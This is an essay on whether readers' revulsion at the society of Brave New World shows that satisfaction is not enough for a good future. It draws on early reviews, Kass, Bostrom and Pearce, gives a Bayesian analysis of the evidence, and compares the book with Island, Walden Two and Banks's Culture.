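Many of the other reviews from 1932 don't show the reaction Russell had, which is evidence that not every normal reader felt as he did. Nicol describes the reception as largely chilly and says that most reviewers were disgruntled or disgusted with what they saw as Huxley's alarmism. Wells said that a writer of Huxley's standing had "no right to betray the future". The essayist Gerald Bullett thought the book merely fantastic as prophecy. G. K. Chesterton said that Huxley hated the future, and that he himself differed only in not believing there was any such future.

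Others thought Huxley was worrying about the wrong thing. The Marxist critic Granville Hicks opened his review by asking what Huxley had found to worry about when there was war in Asia, bankruptcy in Europe and starvation everywhere. The economist Henry Hazlitt remarked sarcastically that an ideal state might need a little suffering and chaos, but that the world had probably never been short of either.

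None of these critics said that the World State would be good. Wells accused Huxley of betraying the future, which makes sense only if Wells thought the World State would be a bad future, and Chesterton implies that he would have hated it if he had believed in it. But a reviewer who says that something will never happen, or that hunger is more urgent, has not said what he would think of it if it did. These reviews are therefore poor evidence of either revulsion at a contented society or approval of it.

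Some of the hostility was toward Huxley as a writer. Charlotte Haldane began her review in Nature by saying that utopias are far more entertaining to write than to read, since planning the future gives an author a sense of power. Haldane had a rival's interest, because she had already published her own novel about the future of genetics. The poet L. A. G. Strong compared Huxley to a man standing beside a midden, shuddering and holding his nose. Strong thought Huxley habitually reacted to the world with disgust, and that the World State was only the latest object of it.

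In a New York Times review of Brave New World, republished by the Conservative Book Club, John Chamberlain found it "a little difficult to take alarm". He could not see why a state that controlled its birth rate, and in which nobody made money from advertising, would need to make a religion of mass production. He also thought that mutations might occur even among laboratory children and produce a Rousseau who would send people back to the hills. He added that the residents could hardly be conscious of Huxley's satire, any more than an angleworm understands Einstein. This last point casts doubt on the revulsion itself, because part of what alarms readers is an irony that residents like Lenina cannot perceive.

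George Orwell, whom Hitchens quotes, thought no society of this kind would last more than a couple of generations, because a ruling class that lived mainly for a good time would lose its vitality. His description fits Henry Foster better than Mond, who gave up physics to govern. His objection still matters because a World State that fell apart within fifty years would not keep its people satisfied, so it would not be a counterexample to the claim that satisfaction is enough for a good future.

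Orwell also thought that Zamyatin's *We* had a political point that Huxley's novel lacked. In *Freedom and Happiness (Review of ‘We’ by Yevgeny Zamyatin)* (The Orwell Foundation), he observed that Huxley in a sense solves the problem of human nature by assuming that treatment before birth and drugs can take care of it. This may be a fault in a political novel, but it makes the World State a better test of whether satisfaction is enough. Such a state doesn't need torturers, so readers have fewer things to condemn besides the satisfaction itself.

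The biochemist Joseph Needham had predicted that people who disapproved of Huxley's world would say that the biology was all wrong and it couldn't happen, though he thought the biology was perfectly right. If he was correct, some of the complaints about plausibility really expressed disapproval. But that is a guess about motives, and it hardly applies to Hicks or Hazlitt, who were not talking about biology.

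In his review for the journal Scrutiny, Needham (1932) also took the residents' contentment seriously. He connected it with a psychologist's theory, which he called extremely plausible, that social discontent comes from sexual frustration, so a society without sexual taboos would produce no born reformers. Yet he thought the loss would be terrible, because such a society would have to give up religion, great art and the tender parts of ethics along with war and superstition. Among the reviews of 1932, his is the best evidence against the claim that satisfaction is enough for a good future, because he found the contentment believable and still condemned the society.

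Rebecca West took the same side. The subtitle of her Daily Telegraph review, *Aldous Huxley on Man's Appalling Future* (West, 1932), refers to modern tendencies that might make his vision come true. She read the novel as a new version of Dostoevsky's story of the Grand Inquisitor, a cardinal who tells the returned Christ that people will be happy only when they have surrendered their freedom. Another essay in The New Atlantis quotes her as calling the novel the most serious religious work for some years.

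A reviewer for a Catholic journal, who signed as V.W., judged that the aesthetic and moral losses in Huxley's world are too great. But V.W. did not think the Savage had shown this. V.W. saw his debate with Mond as a dispute about tastes, in which each man only states his likes and dislikes forcibly. V.W. even thought Mond might seem to be the one defending morality, since the Savage wants suffering and God mainly for the richer experience they bring.

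### Later readers

The novel's title has become a catchphrase. Nicol says that commentators who worry about biotechnology invoke it almost by reflex. *The Modern Synthesis*, a chapter on Huxley and the biologists he knew, argues that popular culture has largely misread the novel as a warning against science, when its satire has more than one target. Huxley once wrote that he would rather be a scientist like Faraday than be Shakespeare. Many people now open the book having already heard that it describes a nightmare, so their horror is not quite a fresh response to the society in it.

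In *Margaret Atwood on why we should all read Brave New World*, the novelist recalls first reading the book at fourteen, in the early 1950s, and still finds it somehow shocking. But she says it is a utopia or a dystopia "depending on your point of view". Its people are beautiful, secure and free from disease and worry, though in a way that "we like to think we would find unacceptable". The phrase "like to think" suggests that she doubts readers would really refuse. She says readers who look in the mirror will see something of both Lenina and the Savage, because people want endless pleasure and also want life to mean more than pleasure. On her account, each reader is divided about the novel's world, as Russell was.

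Bruno, a character in Michel Houellebecq's novel *The Elementary Particles* (1998), goes further. In a scene reprinted in Biblioklept's *Brave New World Is Our Idea of Heaven*, he tells his half-brother that Huxley's society is happy and is exactly the world people are trying to create. He says they want control over their genes, sexual freedom, long youth and plenty of leisure. He knows that everyone calls *Brave New World* a totalitarian nightmare, and he thinks they are hypocrites.

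Bruno is fictional and tipsy, but Houellebecq may not have meant him only as an object of ridicule. Morrey (2013) writes in *Michel Houellebecq* that the novel proposes genetic modification of the human species as the cure for a malaise in French society, and that Houellebecq to some extent confirmed in interviews that he held such views. Bruno also has a real argument, that people's efforts show what they want better than their opinions of a novel do. Its weakness is that he considers the attractions one at a time. Someone who works hard to stay young has not thereby agreed to a world that combines long youth with castes and the end of families. Bruno welcomes the end of families but leaves the castes off his list.

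A commenter under the passage asks who Bruno means by "we", and the same question applies to Russell's "every normal reader". None of these writers measured how common the revulsion is. Most of them were critics or novelists, who would lose more than most people in a state that locks Shakespeare away. A miner with bad lungs who read the novel in 1932 might have given more weight to the light work and the absence of disease.

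### Disgust, refusal and judgement

People use "revulsion" for reactions that can occur separately. One is disgust, a feeling that requires no opinion. Russell felt it even when he thought the World State an improvement. Many medical students feel it at their first dissection without concluding that dissection is wrong.

Readers' unwillingness to move to the World State in *Brave New World* depends on the lives they already have. A reader with a husband and a shelf of novels would have to give up both. The Savage is miserable in London because he grew up elsewhere, while Fanny, who grew up there, gets on very well. His refusal shows only that the place is bad for him. To set aside what they would lose by moving, readers could ask whether they would want a newborn child to grow up there.

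Readers may also judge that the residents fare badly, even if they feel no disgust. Or they may judge that the world as a whole is bad, as V.W. did in saying that it sacrifices too much.

Only the judgement that the fictional world is not good contradicts the claim that satisfaction is enough for a good future. Readers' other reactions can still be reasons to look harder, just as unease about a contract is a reason to reread it before signing.

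Writers on the novel often shift from one kind of reaction to another. Russell reports disgust and a wavering judgement. The Savage refuses the World State's comforts for himself. Atwood predicts that readers would refuse them, then partly retracts the prediction. Only a few, such as Needham and V.W., clearly condemn the society as a whole.

### Turning the reaction into an argument

A 2020 essay in the online magazine Spiked describes happiness as Huxley's one important addition to the dystopia, because it forces readers to ask why the society is evil at all. The simplest argument from the novel treats the World State as a counterexample:

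1. If the sufficiency claim is true, every future in which everyone is and stays satisfied is good.
2. In the World State, everyone is and stays satisfied.
3. The World State is not a good future.
4. Therefore, the sufficiency claim is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The claim covers every satisfied future, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. A defender of the claim has to reject premise 2 or premise 3.

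Premise 2 is false of the novel as Huxley wrote it. Helmholtz, Lenina and the babies on the electrified floor are all counterexamples. A critic of the sufficiency claim can repair the premise by stipulating a World State in which the conditioning never fails or hurts. But Russell and Needham were reacting to Huxley's version, so someone would have to present the repaired version to readers and see whether they still recoiled.

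The castes affect the argument differently from the shocks. A shocked baby is in pain, so its treatment counts against premise 2, but a contented Epsilon is not in pain. If the state's stunting of him makes the World State bad even though he enjoys every day of his life, then premise 3 is true and the sufficiency claim is false. A defender could still claim that satisfaction is enough in any society that wrongs nobody, and the Epsilon would be no counterexample to that. A critic who wants to show that people also need truth or self-determination has to find a case without castes.

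Most readers who accept premise 3 do so out of revulsion, because the World State strikes them as bad. Mond would deny the premise and repeat that happiness is never grand. If the reader answers that the World State is obviously bad, and Mond answers that it obviously isn't, neither has given the other a reason.

A more cautious argument starts from something that both of them accept, namely that readers react as they do, and asks what best explains it:

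1. Many readers recoil from the World State and judge it bad.
2. If a good future needs something besides satisfaction, and readers can tell when that something is missing, this would explain their reaction.
3. No other explanation does as well.
4. Therefore, satisfaction is probably not enough.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. Doctors use it when they infer a disease from its symptoms. The conclusion is only probable, because another explanation may turn out to be better. Here, readers may instead be reacting to the castes, to Huxley's satirical storytelling, or to the strangeness of a life unlike their own.

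### How much the revulsion is worth as evidence

A reader's revulsion is evidence that satisfaction is not enough only if the reader would have been less likely to feel it if satisfaction were enough. Similarly, a bad review is almost no evidence against a book if the critic dislikes every book, but it is good evidence if the critic is usually generous. Russell stated the general rule in *The Scientific Outlook*, a year before his review. In a passage that Papineau quotes, he says that a good hypothesis accounts for facts that would otherwise be improbable, and that the more improbable they would be, the better they support it. The standard example is Arthur Eddington's observation in 1919 that light bends as it passes the sun, which was strong evidence for Einstein's theory because nobody would have expected it otherwise.

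Bayes's theorem turns the rule into arithmetic. Let I stand for "satisfaction is insufficient", S for "satisfaction is sufficient" and R for "this reader recoils". P(R | I) means the probability that the reader recoils if satisfaction is insufficient. Then:

P(I | R) = P(I) × P(R | I) ÷ [P(I) × P(R | I) + P(S) × P(R | S)]

These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose somebody begins undecided, giving I (satisfaction is insufficient) and S (satisfaction is sufficient) a probability of 0.5 each, and thinks a reader would recoil with probability 0.9 if I is true but only 0.3 if S is true. When a reader recoils, the probability of I rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. Now suppose that Huxley's castes and satire would make most readers recoil even if satisfaction is sufficient, so that the second probability is 0.8 instead of 0.3. The same reaction then raises the probability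 of I only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%.

If readers were equally likely to feel revulsion whether or not satisfaction is enough for a good future, their revulsion would not be evidence either way. That would happen if their feelings about imaginary societies came entirely from upbringing or evolution and had no connection with what is good. So the argument needs some reason to think that readers can detect a missing good, however imperfectly. Some philosophers hold that what is good depends on what people would approve of after full reflection, and on their view readers' reactions are more closely connected to what is good. Even then, initial revulsion would not settle the matter, because Russell felt it and went on reflecting without reaching a stable answer.

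The starting point matters too. This table uses the same invented probabilities for people who begin with different opinions:

| Initial probability that satisfaction is insufficient | After one reader recoils, if 0.3 would recoil anyway | After one reader recoils, if 0.8 would recoil anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 75% | 53% |
| 90% | 96% | 91% |

Someone like Mond, who is nearly sure that satisfaction is enough, could accept the more favourable figures and still think he is probably right. That would be reasonable if he had good grounds for his confidence to begin with.

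Millions of people have read the novel, but their reactions are not independent of one another. They all read about the same Epsilons in the same satirical prose, and many had heard beforehand that the book was a nightmare. If the satire made the first reader recoil, it probably made the tenth recoil as well. With the weaker figures of 0.9 and 0.8, ten readers who all recoiled would take an undecided person from 50% to about 76% only if their reactions were independent. A thousand more readers of the same text would add very little evidence, but a few dozen readers of a version without castes or satire might add a lot.

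A reader's lack of revulsion is also evidence, and it is strongest if revulsion reliably detects that satisfaction is not enough. On the favourable figures, a reader has a 0.1 chance of feeling no revulsion if satisfaction is insufficient and a 0.7 chance if it is sufficient. One real reader who honestly agreed with Bruno would therefore lower an undecided person's confidence that satisfaction is insufficient from 50% to 12.5%, or to about 33% on the weaker figures. Nobody can treat the horrified readers as perceptive and dismiss the others as insensitive without independent evidence of which readers are perceptive.

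The probabilities also depend on which reaction the reader reports. Disgust is easy to provoke, so the probability that a reader "would recoil anyway" should be high. A considered judgement that the world is bad, made after allowing for the castes and Huxley's tone, is harder to produce by accident, so its probability should be lower. Needham's verdict is therefore stronger evidence than disgust alone, though he did not separate the castes from the other things he disliked.

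Some evidence suggests that readers often feel disgust at happy societies, even ones they are meant to admire. Wells and Huxley meant readers to admire the societies in *Men Like Gods* and *Island*, but Huxley recoiled from the first and some critics recoiled from the second. These readers may have noticed that something was missing from both societies, and Wells's Utopians do practise eugenics. But they may simply dislike happy societies, in which case their revulsion at the World State would be weak evidence that it lacks something important.

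## What do readers find missing?

Anyone who treats the revulsion as evidence of a missing good should be able to say which good, but readers of *Brave New World* disagree. They have proposed knowledge of the truth, self-determination, developed capacities, love, achievement in art and science, and variety. The World State is short of all six, so we can't tell from the novel alone which of them a reader misses.

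A few readers think nothing is missing. The blog post *Thoughts on Re-reading Brave New World* recalls an argument with an economist who thought the World State a utopia because everyone was happy in the place conditioning had prepared for them. The blogger replies that the residents might report great happiness but do not seem to be flourishing. This reply leaves open what they lack, because "flourishing" could mean any of the six goods.

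### Kass's contented cow and Bostrom's reply

Leon Kass, a physician who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, has taught the novel for years. His students find it revolting, but he thinks they give the wrong reasons. In *Brave new biology*, Kass (2006) says they object first to the castes. He answers that every caste is equally content, that class envy has disappeared, and that Alphas and Deltas lead much the same life of routine work and trivial amusement. He even suggests, admitting that he means to provoke, that the World State is more egalitarian than any society in history. The students object next to the lack of freedom. Kass takes this more seriously but denies that it is the central defect, because free people can choose the same shallow relationships and pastimes. He is repelled most by the "dehumanization and degradation" of the residents, who have lost the ways of feeling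 and acting that make a human life deep, above all its loves and longings.

Neither of Kass's answers to the students quite works. He says that everyone in the World State is equally healthy, but the hatchery staff have starved the lower castes' brains of oxygen, and that injury is unequal treatment even if they are content. His point about freedom shows that freedom is not enough for a good life, but not that the lack of it is a minor fault or that readers are wrong to recoil from it. Kass concedes in a note that Huxley apparently thought the lack of freedom was the central problem, since the novel's epigraph looks forward to a society "less 'perfect,' and more free".

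Kass also draws a prediction from the novel. He writes that once people gain technical mastery over human nature, they will inevitably end up homogenised, mediocre and pacified by drugs, and that man in his moment of triumph will become "a contented cow" (quoted in Bostrom, 2005, *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*).

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who favours using technology to enhance human abilities, agrees that the World State is a terrible place. He calls it static, totalitarian and caste-bound, and its culture a wasteland. But he denies that its people are enhanced, calling them "subhuman rather than posthuman". The state deliberately gave most of them intellectual disabilities, and it discourages nearly everyone else from independent thought and conditions them not to want it. On this reading, Huxley wrote about rulers who use technology to cripple people, which is the opposite of what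 Bostrom recommends. In a later essay, *Dignity and Enhancement* (Bostrom 2008), he also complains that Kass offers no theory or data to support the word "inevitable".

Bostrom's argument about prediction is the stronger one, but the two men disagree less than they seem to about whether satisfaction is enough, since both look at contented people and find something missing. Bostrom thinks the missing good is developed capacities, but the way he states this combines two complaints. Crippling someone injures them, so it is unclear whether readers object to the injury or to the limited capacities that result. If the hatchery instead left every embryo unaltered and selected those that would naturally grow into people like Epsilons, nobody would have been injured. Readers who still objected would think that a world of such limited people is a poor one however they came about, and those who stopped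 objecting would have been reacting to the injury.

The main objection to the view that readers miss developed capacities is that capacities seem to matter mostly for what people do with them. A brilliant Alpha who plays Obstacle Golf every day until he dies keeps his capacities, but many readers would still think something had gone wrong.

In the later essay, Bostrom suggests another thing the residents lack, which he calls dignity as a quality. He takes his account from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who thought that composure and restraint were marks of dignity, and that pliability and unresisting adaptation were its opposites. Soma gives Huxley's characters a kind of composure, but their upbringing trains them to adapt without resistance. The Director's secret of happiness, liking what one has got to do, is close to Kolnai's definition of indignity. Bostrom accordingly calls the residents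 contented "citizen-blobs". But he counts dignity as only one virtue among several, and he leaves open whether a very pleasant life without it would be worse than an ordinary one. The lack of dignity may therefore explain why readers look down on Lenina, but it need not mean that her life goes badly for her.

### Truth and self-determination

A person may want her happiness to be about something real. The President's Council, under Kass, clearly stated this case for truth. *Brave New World versus Island* (Schermer, 2007) quotes the Council as saying that soma separates the feeling of happiness from leading a good life, and inner sensation from everything outside. Robert Nozick's imagined "experience machine", which gives its users any experiences they like while they float in a tank, raises the same concern.

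Ignorance of the truth explains readers' revulsion much better in some stories than in others. Most of the community in *The Giver* seems not to know that "release" means killing, and Jonas is horrified when he finds out. In "The Machine Stops", Vashti wrongly believes that nobody can live on the surface of the earth. But Lenina, in *Brave New World*, knows that the state conditions children and what soma is for. She is ignorant of history and literature, but would probably be bored if someone told her about them. Ignorance is therefore a weak explanation of why readers recoil from her life.

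The lack of self-determination explains more of readers' revulsion. Bernard refuses soma because he would rather be "Myself and nasty" than somebody else who is jolly. Maartje Schermer, a Dutch medical ethicist, thinks it is too simple to call him authentic and Lenina fake, as readers often do. If being authentic means acting on one's own values, Lenina is completely authentic when she takes soma, because she shares the World State's values without reservation. Schermer is troubled that the state has made people who almost entirely lack the critical faculties they would need to examine those values. Her account connects self-determination with capacities, because people cannot shape their own lives if nobody ever let them develop the ability to question how they live.

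If a lack of self-determination explains readers' revulsion at the World State, they probably miss control over their private lives more than political power. Most readers have very little political power themselves, since one vote among millions hardly ever changes anything, and nobody is repelled by the life of a Dane who takes no interest in politics. But the Dane can still change jobs, marry, move to Portugal or disagree with what she was taught as a child.

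### Love, art and variety

Kass's own answer centres on love. He argues that people come to love deeply because they are mortal, needy creatures who reproduce sexually. In his view, sexual desire draws them out of themselves, children give a couple a shared good, and all the higher human aspirations develop from this. He thinks Huxley deliberately opened his novel in a hatchery. He considers it dehumanising to separate procreation from sex and love, "no matter how good the product".

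He is more convincing about love than about reproduction. Parents who adopt a child or conceive one through IVF love it as other parents do, so growing babies in bottles cannot by itself explain why nobody in London loves anybody. The World State has also abolished parents and taught everyone from infancy that attachment is indecent. Mond's objection to love itself is harder to answer. He thinks people are better off without love, because those who love fear loss and sometimes wreck their lives over it.

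David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish all suffering, discusses this loss in *Brave New World?*, an essay on his site HedWeb. He imagines a friend who says he might be sad if you died, but would not let it spoil his whole day. Such a person would hardly be a friend, and the residents of Huxley's society are all like that. But Pearce thinks drugs and genetic changes could make people kinder and more loving as well as happier, and he points to MDMA, which seems to do both for a few hours.

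Pearce makes a similar argument about art. Helmholtz and the Savage believe that great writing needs suffering, and Mond agrees. In the section headed *Philistine*, Pearce replies that a work's greatness depends partly on how it strikes its audience. He thinks present-day readers admire tragedies about murder and betrayal because their own emotional lives are often wretched. People with happier brains might find those works unedifying and make others that present-day readers could not appreciate. This may be true, but it doesn't defend the World State, whose only new art is propaganda and the feelies. A stronger objection to art as the missing good is that very few people in any society produce great art or science, so if a life without such achievement were repellent, most real lives would be too.

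Readers may miss variety. Pearce himself is scathing about the World State's stagnation. Research has stopped, ideas do not circulate, and the residents are too comfortable to leave their rut. He suggests that optimists like him dislike the place because boredom is the main unpleasantness in their lives. This weakens variety as an answer, because the residents are not bored, and a reader who shudders at the monotony may only be imagining how he would feel after a month there.

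### Pearce's answer: the happiness is too poor

Pearce thinks the World State mainly lacks happiness itself. None of its residents, of any caste, strikes Pearce as very happy. They are docile and mostly content, but life for them is "somehow a bit flat". The state has removed ecstasy along with despair, and Mond boasts to the students of protecting people from having emotions at all. Soma works like a tranquilliser. It brings no insight, deepens no friendship and does not reconcile Bernard to his position. The state also still gives children electric shocks. Pearce sees no reason why a state with such control over the brain could not make an Alpha enjoy menial work.

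Pearce thinks Huxley gave the World State these features to alienate readers. He says the result has been harmful, delaying research into chemical happiness and leaving depressed people untreated because they are afraid of becoming zombies. He proposes that people live on "gradients of bliss". They would still feel better at some times than at others, and so could still learn from experience, but their worst moments would be better than the best moments of people today.

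If Pearce is right, the revulsion is not evidence against the claim that satisfaction is enough for a good future. Readers would be recoiling from a place with too little satisfaction, or a poor kind of it, and their reaction to such a place cannot show that full satisfaction would fall short. But Fanny and Benito feel pleasure, are calm and approve of their lives, so they are satisfied in the ordinary sense. A defender of the claim who uses this reply therefore has to say that ordinary satisfaction is not enough, and explain how much more is needed.

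In *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, a reply to Pearce, Charles McCormick grants for the sake of argument that everyone gets the new treatments, that they work as promised and that nobody uses them to prop up the social order. He still objects that the people who challenge injustice are usually those who suffer from it. Blissful people might have no motive to change anything, and might retreat into virtual worlds more enjoyable than the real one. Pearce answers in another piece on HedWeb that low mood evolved partly as a way of submitting to hardship, so people with better moods and stronger motivation would be harder to rule.

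Neither of them has much evidence, and the dispute is partly irrelevant. If there are victims who suffer while others enjoy themselves, not everyone is satisfied, so the claim that satisfaction is sufficient gives no support to such a world. Pearce would condemn it too. He imagines an advanced civilisation in perpetual bliss and says it made one catastrophic mistake by turning inwards without rescuing the creatures that still suffer elsewhere. To threaten the sufficiency claim, McCormick would need to show that there can be injustice in a world where nobody minds anything.

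The psychologist Brock Bastian doubts that Pearce's paradise is possible, because people get used to pleasures and enjoy a hot bath more after a cold one. *The Other Side of Happiness* (Bastian, 2018) also describes two studies in which researchers at Ohio State University gave 167 students either a gramme of paracetamol or a placebo and showed them forty pictures, from very unpleasant to very pleasant. Those who had taken the painkiller reacted less strongly to both kinds, but judged the amount of blue in the pictures no differently. This looks a little like the flattening Pearce complains of in soma. But it concerns one existing painkiller, and Pearce proposes treatments that nobody has yet developed. Even if those treatments proved impossible, the sufficiency claim would be unaffected, because it is about what would be good if everyone were satisfied.

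A better reply to Pearce is that his own examples include more than bliss. He says future people could resemble a cross between Jesus and Einstein, with more empathy than anyone has now and with AI tools to correct their rose-tinted view of things. His paradise therefore contains love, insight, developed capacities and endless variety as well as bliss, and any of these may be what attracts a reader to it.

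To test whether bliss is enough, one would have to keep it and take everything else away. Experimenters have come close to this with rats. A rat with an electrode in its brain's reward areas will press a lever to stimulate itself, ignoring food and mates, until it collapses. Bostrom imagines a human in the same condition, with pleasure that never runs out, and judges that the loss of dignity would be catastrophic. He adds that hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for a person, implies that this life would be better than an ordinary one. Readers who recoil from it cannot be objecting to a lack of pleasure. Pearce could say that the pleasure is still of a poor kind, but he would then have to explain what makes a pleasure rich without mentioning love or understanding.

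More generally, he puts pleasure first because the scale from pain to pleasure seems to show people directly what is valuable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this style of argument "meta-ethical hedonism" and thinks it is a bad one. If the value of pleasure is something beyond the pleasure itself, then feeling pleasure does not explain how people know it is valuable, and they have no more direct access to its value than to the value of love or knowledge.

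### Huxley's Island

A story that changed only one feature of the World State would help to separate these answers. Three well-known utopias partly serve this purpose, since each has a contented population but also has some of what Huxley's London lacks.

*Island* is the closest counterpart to *Brave New World*. Will Farnaby, a journalist who secretly works for an oil magnate, is shipwrecked on Pala, a Pacific island that has been at peace for 120 years. A Buddhist king and a Scottish doctor founded its society. Pala is so much pleasanter than the World State that the similarities are easy to miss. Adults there also condition children and assign jobs by physique and temperament. People have sex freely and take a drug called moksha-medicine. A leading islander sums up their aim: "Our wish is to be happy, our ambition to be fully human."

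The drug has the opposite purpose from soma. Most islanders take it only a few times a year, to see themselves and their place in the world more clearly, and they prepare for it by meditating. They also accept grief and death, and teach each other how to face them. Children live with their natural parents but belong to a group of families who help bring them up. Crown Prince Murugan objects that the visions are not real. Dr Robert, who defends the drug, says that music does not refer to anything outside itself either, and that the visions can still open a person's eyes and transform his life.

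The comparison between Pala and the World State comes closest to isolating awareness as what readers find missing. Pala also has conditioning and a mood-altering drug, yet Schermer expects readers to find it more attractive, which suggests that neither of these repels them. She adds that a drug's effects depend heavily on the society around it, and that soma could not have its effect without an entertainment industry and people who lack critical faculties. Lack of pluralism doesn't seem decisive either, because by her account Pala and the World State each have a single view of the good life.

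But Huxley changed much else in *Island*. Pala has no castes or stunted embryos, and its people love their children. They also grieve when someone dies, so even their satisfaction differs from that of the Londoners in *Brave New World*. Schermer suggests that the two novels may express one view of the good life, with *Brave New World* showing its opposite. If so, *Island* mainly shows what Huxley thought was missing. Huxley himself noted that some of the novel's critics disliked Pala anyway.

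### Skinner's Walden Two

The behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner published *Walden Two* in 1948. It describes an American rural community of about a thousand people who work some four hours a day, bring up their children in common and make a lot of music. Trainers teach small children self-control by giving them lollipops that they may eat later only if they have not licked them. A few unelected Planners run the community. Its founder, Frazier, openly tells visitors that members nearly always do what they want, and that the Planners make sure they want what is best for themselves and the community.

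Skinner meant *Walden Two* as a recommendation, and some readers liked it enough to found communities of their own, but others hated it. In the novel, a visiting philosopher, Castle, accuses the community's founder, Frazier, of being a despot. The critic Joseph Wood Krutch attacked the book in *The Measure of Man* (1954), calling such places ignoble utopias and defending the belief that people can reason and choose for themselves. Skinner answered in his essay *Freedom and the Control of Men* (1955) that his critics seemed to object only that somebody had planned the members' lives. He thought they would have admired the same way of life if it had developed without a planner in some remote part of the world.

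Skinner's reply is a good thought experiment. He imagines two communities whose members are equally happy, healthy and capable, and whose customs differ only in how they arose. Someone who objects only to the planned community cannot be missing love, art or pleasure, because both have the same amount. Self-determination is the most likely remaining candidate, but custom also shapes children without asking them. The difference may be that in Walden Two particular people hold the power to shape everyone else's wants. Readers may object to this because they fear that those people or their successors will abuse that power. To test whether self-determination matters for its own sake, a reader would have to assume that the Planners stay kind for ever, and then see whether the objection remains.

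Skinner's community differs from the World State in other ways too. Its members join as adults or grow up knowing that they can leave, and the outside world is a few miles away. Skinner was also advocating a real programme, three years after the defeat of Hitler, so his critics had practical reasons for alarm that readers of a satire do not have.

### Banks's Culture

The novelist Iain M. Banks set most of his science fiction in the Culture, a galaxy-wide civilisation of about thirty trillion people. In *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks 1994), he describes a society where nothing is compulsory, including work. People live for three or four centuries, are somewhat cleverer than their ancestors, can change sex at will, and have glands that release drugs into the blood on command. Very capable artificial intelligences called Minds run the starships and the huge ring-shaped habitats where most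 people live.

Banks gives these people many of the things that Mond withholds. Education continues until death. Anyone can call a referendum on any issue, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. People who dislike the Culture can leave it. Even the drugs serve a purpose that Mond would never allow. Banks says that if most people chose to spend their time intoxicated, their society would take this as a sign that something was wrong with reality and try to improve it.

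How much power the Culture's humans have remains unclear. Heath (2017) says in *Why the Culture Wins* that a benevolent technocracy of Minds makes all the important decisions, and *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* in The New Atlantis agrees that the Minds govern. Banks's notes partly support this. He writes that humans are unnecessary to a starship and have a status aboard it "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and that even the most arrogant ships pretend to listen to their guests. But he also says that ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight the Idiran War, and that those who voted against it broke away. A population that can refuse to go to war has some power, though each Mind also voted and had far more influence over opinion than an ordinary person.

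In the novels, outsiders speak enviously of how much fun the Culture is. But Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas* (1987), fights against it on the side of a religious empire. He says its people have surrendered their humanity to machines. The philosopher Joseph Heath thinks Horza really wants depth. With scarcity gone, everything in the Culture has become a game, its warships have joke names, and nothing anyone does seems to matter. The Culture has no castes, ignorance or feeble pleasures, so Horza cannot be objecting to those.

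Banks half agrees with Horza. He says that people in the Culture would find it "a slightly empty existence" only to enjoy themselves, and that they need the good works of Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations, to feel useful, even if only vicariously. This is compatible with the sufficiency claim, although it sounds like an admission that satisfaction is not enough. If people feel empty without useful work, they are not fully satisfied, and the work matters at least partly because it satisfies them. The claim would be in doubt if usefulness still mattered to people who had never felt its absence.

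### What the comparisons can separate

The table sets the four societies side by side. The last row rests on scattered opinions and not on any count of readers.

| | World State | Pala | Walden Two | The Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the truth | Little, except among the Controllers | A central aim | Members know that Planners shape their wants | Extensive |
| Self-determination | Almost none | Some, within one shared way of life | Members can leave but do not elect the Planners | Wide in private life, doubtful in public affairs |
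| Developed capacities | Stunted in most people | Yes | Yes | Enhanced |
| Love | Taught to be indecent | Strong | Ordinary, with shared child-rearing | Ordinary, in loose families |
| Art and science | Suppressed | Mainly in the service of daily life | Encouraged | Open to all, though Minds do most things better |
| Variety | Very little | Little | Some, through experiments with customs | Great variety of people, slow change |
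| Readers' reactions | Mostly hostile | More favourable, with some dislike | Sharply divided | Largely favourable, with some unease |

Developed capacities and love are plausible answers, since all three of the more attractive societies have them and the World State does not. But they always appear together, and with greater knowledge of the truth, so the comparisons do not show which of them improves readers' reactions. The removal of the castes and the brain damage might explain most of the improvement. Art and science also return in every case. Separating the effects of these goods would require a story about a society of clever, well-informed people who love nobody, or of loving people with the minds of Epsilons, and no well-known story describes either.

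Self-determination has more distinctive support, because Walden Two and the Culture supply most of the other goods and the remaining complaints are largely about who is in charge. But Krutch's complaint may partly reflect a fear of bad planners, and Horza's may be about meaning instead. Variety has the weakest support, because Pala has little more of it than the World State and is still more appealing.

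Pearce could point out that people in all three societies also seem happier than Lenina, so better happiness would explain readers' friendlier reactions as well as love or knowledge does. Walden Two is the hardest case for him, because its critics object to the place without saying that its members are drugged, dull or secretly miserable.

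## Does the way the stories are told produce the revulsion?

Huxley recommends Pala to his readers and mocks the World State, so readers who prefer Pala may be responding partly to how he tells the two stories. An author can describe the same contented people with affection or with contempt. If contempt would make readers recoil from any society, their revulsion at the World State is weak evidence that it lacks something.

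Everyone agrees that these stories are written to influence their readers. They disagree about how much of the revulsion comes from the way the stories are told, and whether any objection would remain if they were told differently.

### Satire, slang and Huxley's dislike of crowds

Much of the comedy in *Brave New World* comes from its vocabulary. Huxley's Londoners swear by Ford, play Centrifugal Bumble-puppy and sing "Orgy-porgy" at services that end in group sex. The words make their contentment look silly before the reader has considered whether anything is wrong with it. A hostile writer could make almost any pleasure look silly this way, for instance by describing tennis as paying to hit a ball over a net until somebody fails. Farrell notices that Huxley does this even to Mond's serious point that people cannot judge one society by the standards of another. Mond makes it by saying that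 nobody can play Electro-magnetic Golf by the rules of Centrifugal Bumble-puppy.

Some of the first reviewers complained that the novel was slanted. Bloom quotes M. C. Dawson, who called it "a lugubrious and heavy-handed piece of propaganda", and a New Statesman reviewer who found "sardonic little splinters of hate" in it.

Huxley's other writings suggest where the hate came from. According to Farrell, he regarded mass entertainment as a threat to civilisation and openly disliked democracy. He wrote that "half-wits fairly ask for dictators", and rejected the idea that all men are equal as plainly untrue. He called Los Angeles "the City of Dreadful Joy". In a letter he described California as the closest thing to Utopia on the planet, but said that after twenty-four hours there one began to pine for the slums of Dostoevsky's St Petersburg. In "The Boundaries of Utopia", an essay from about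 the time of the novel, he argued that some experiences are precious only because few people have them.

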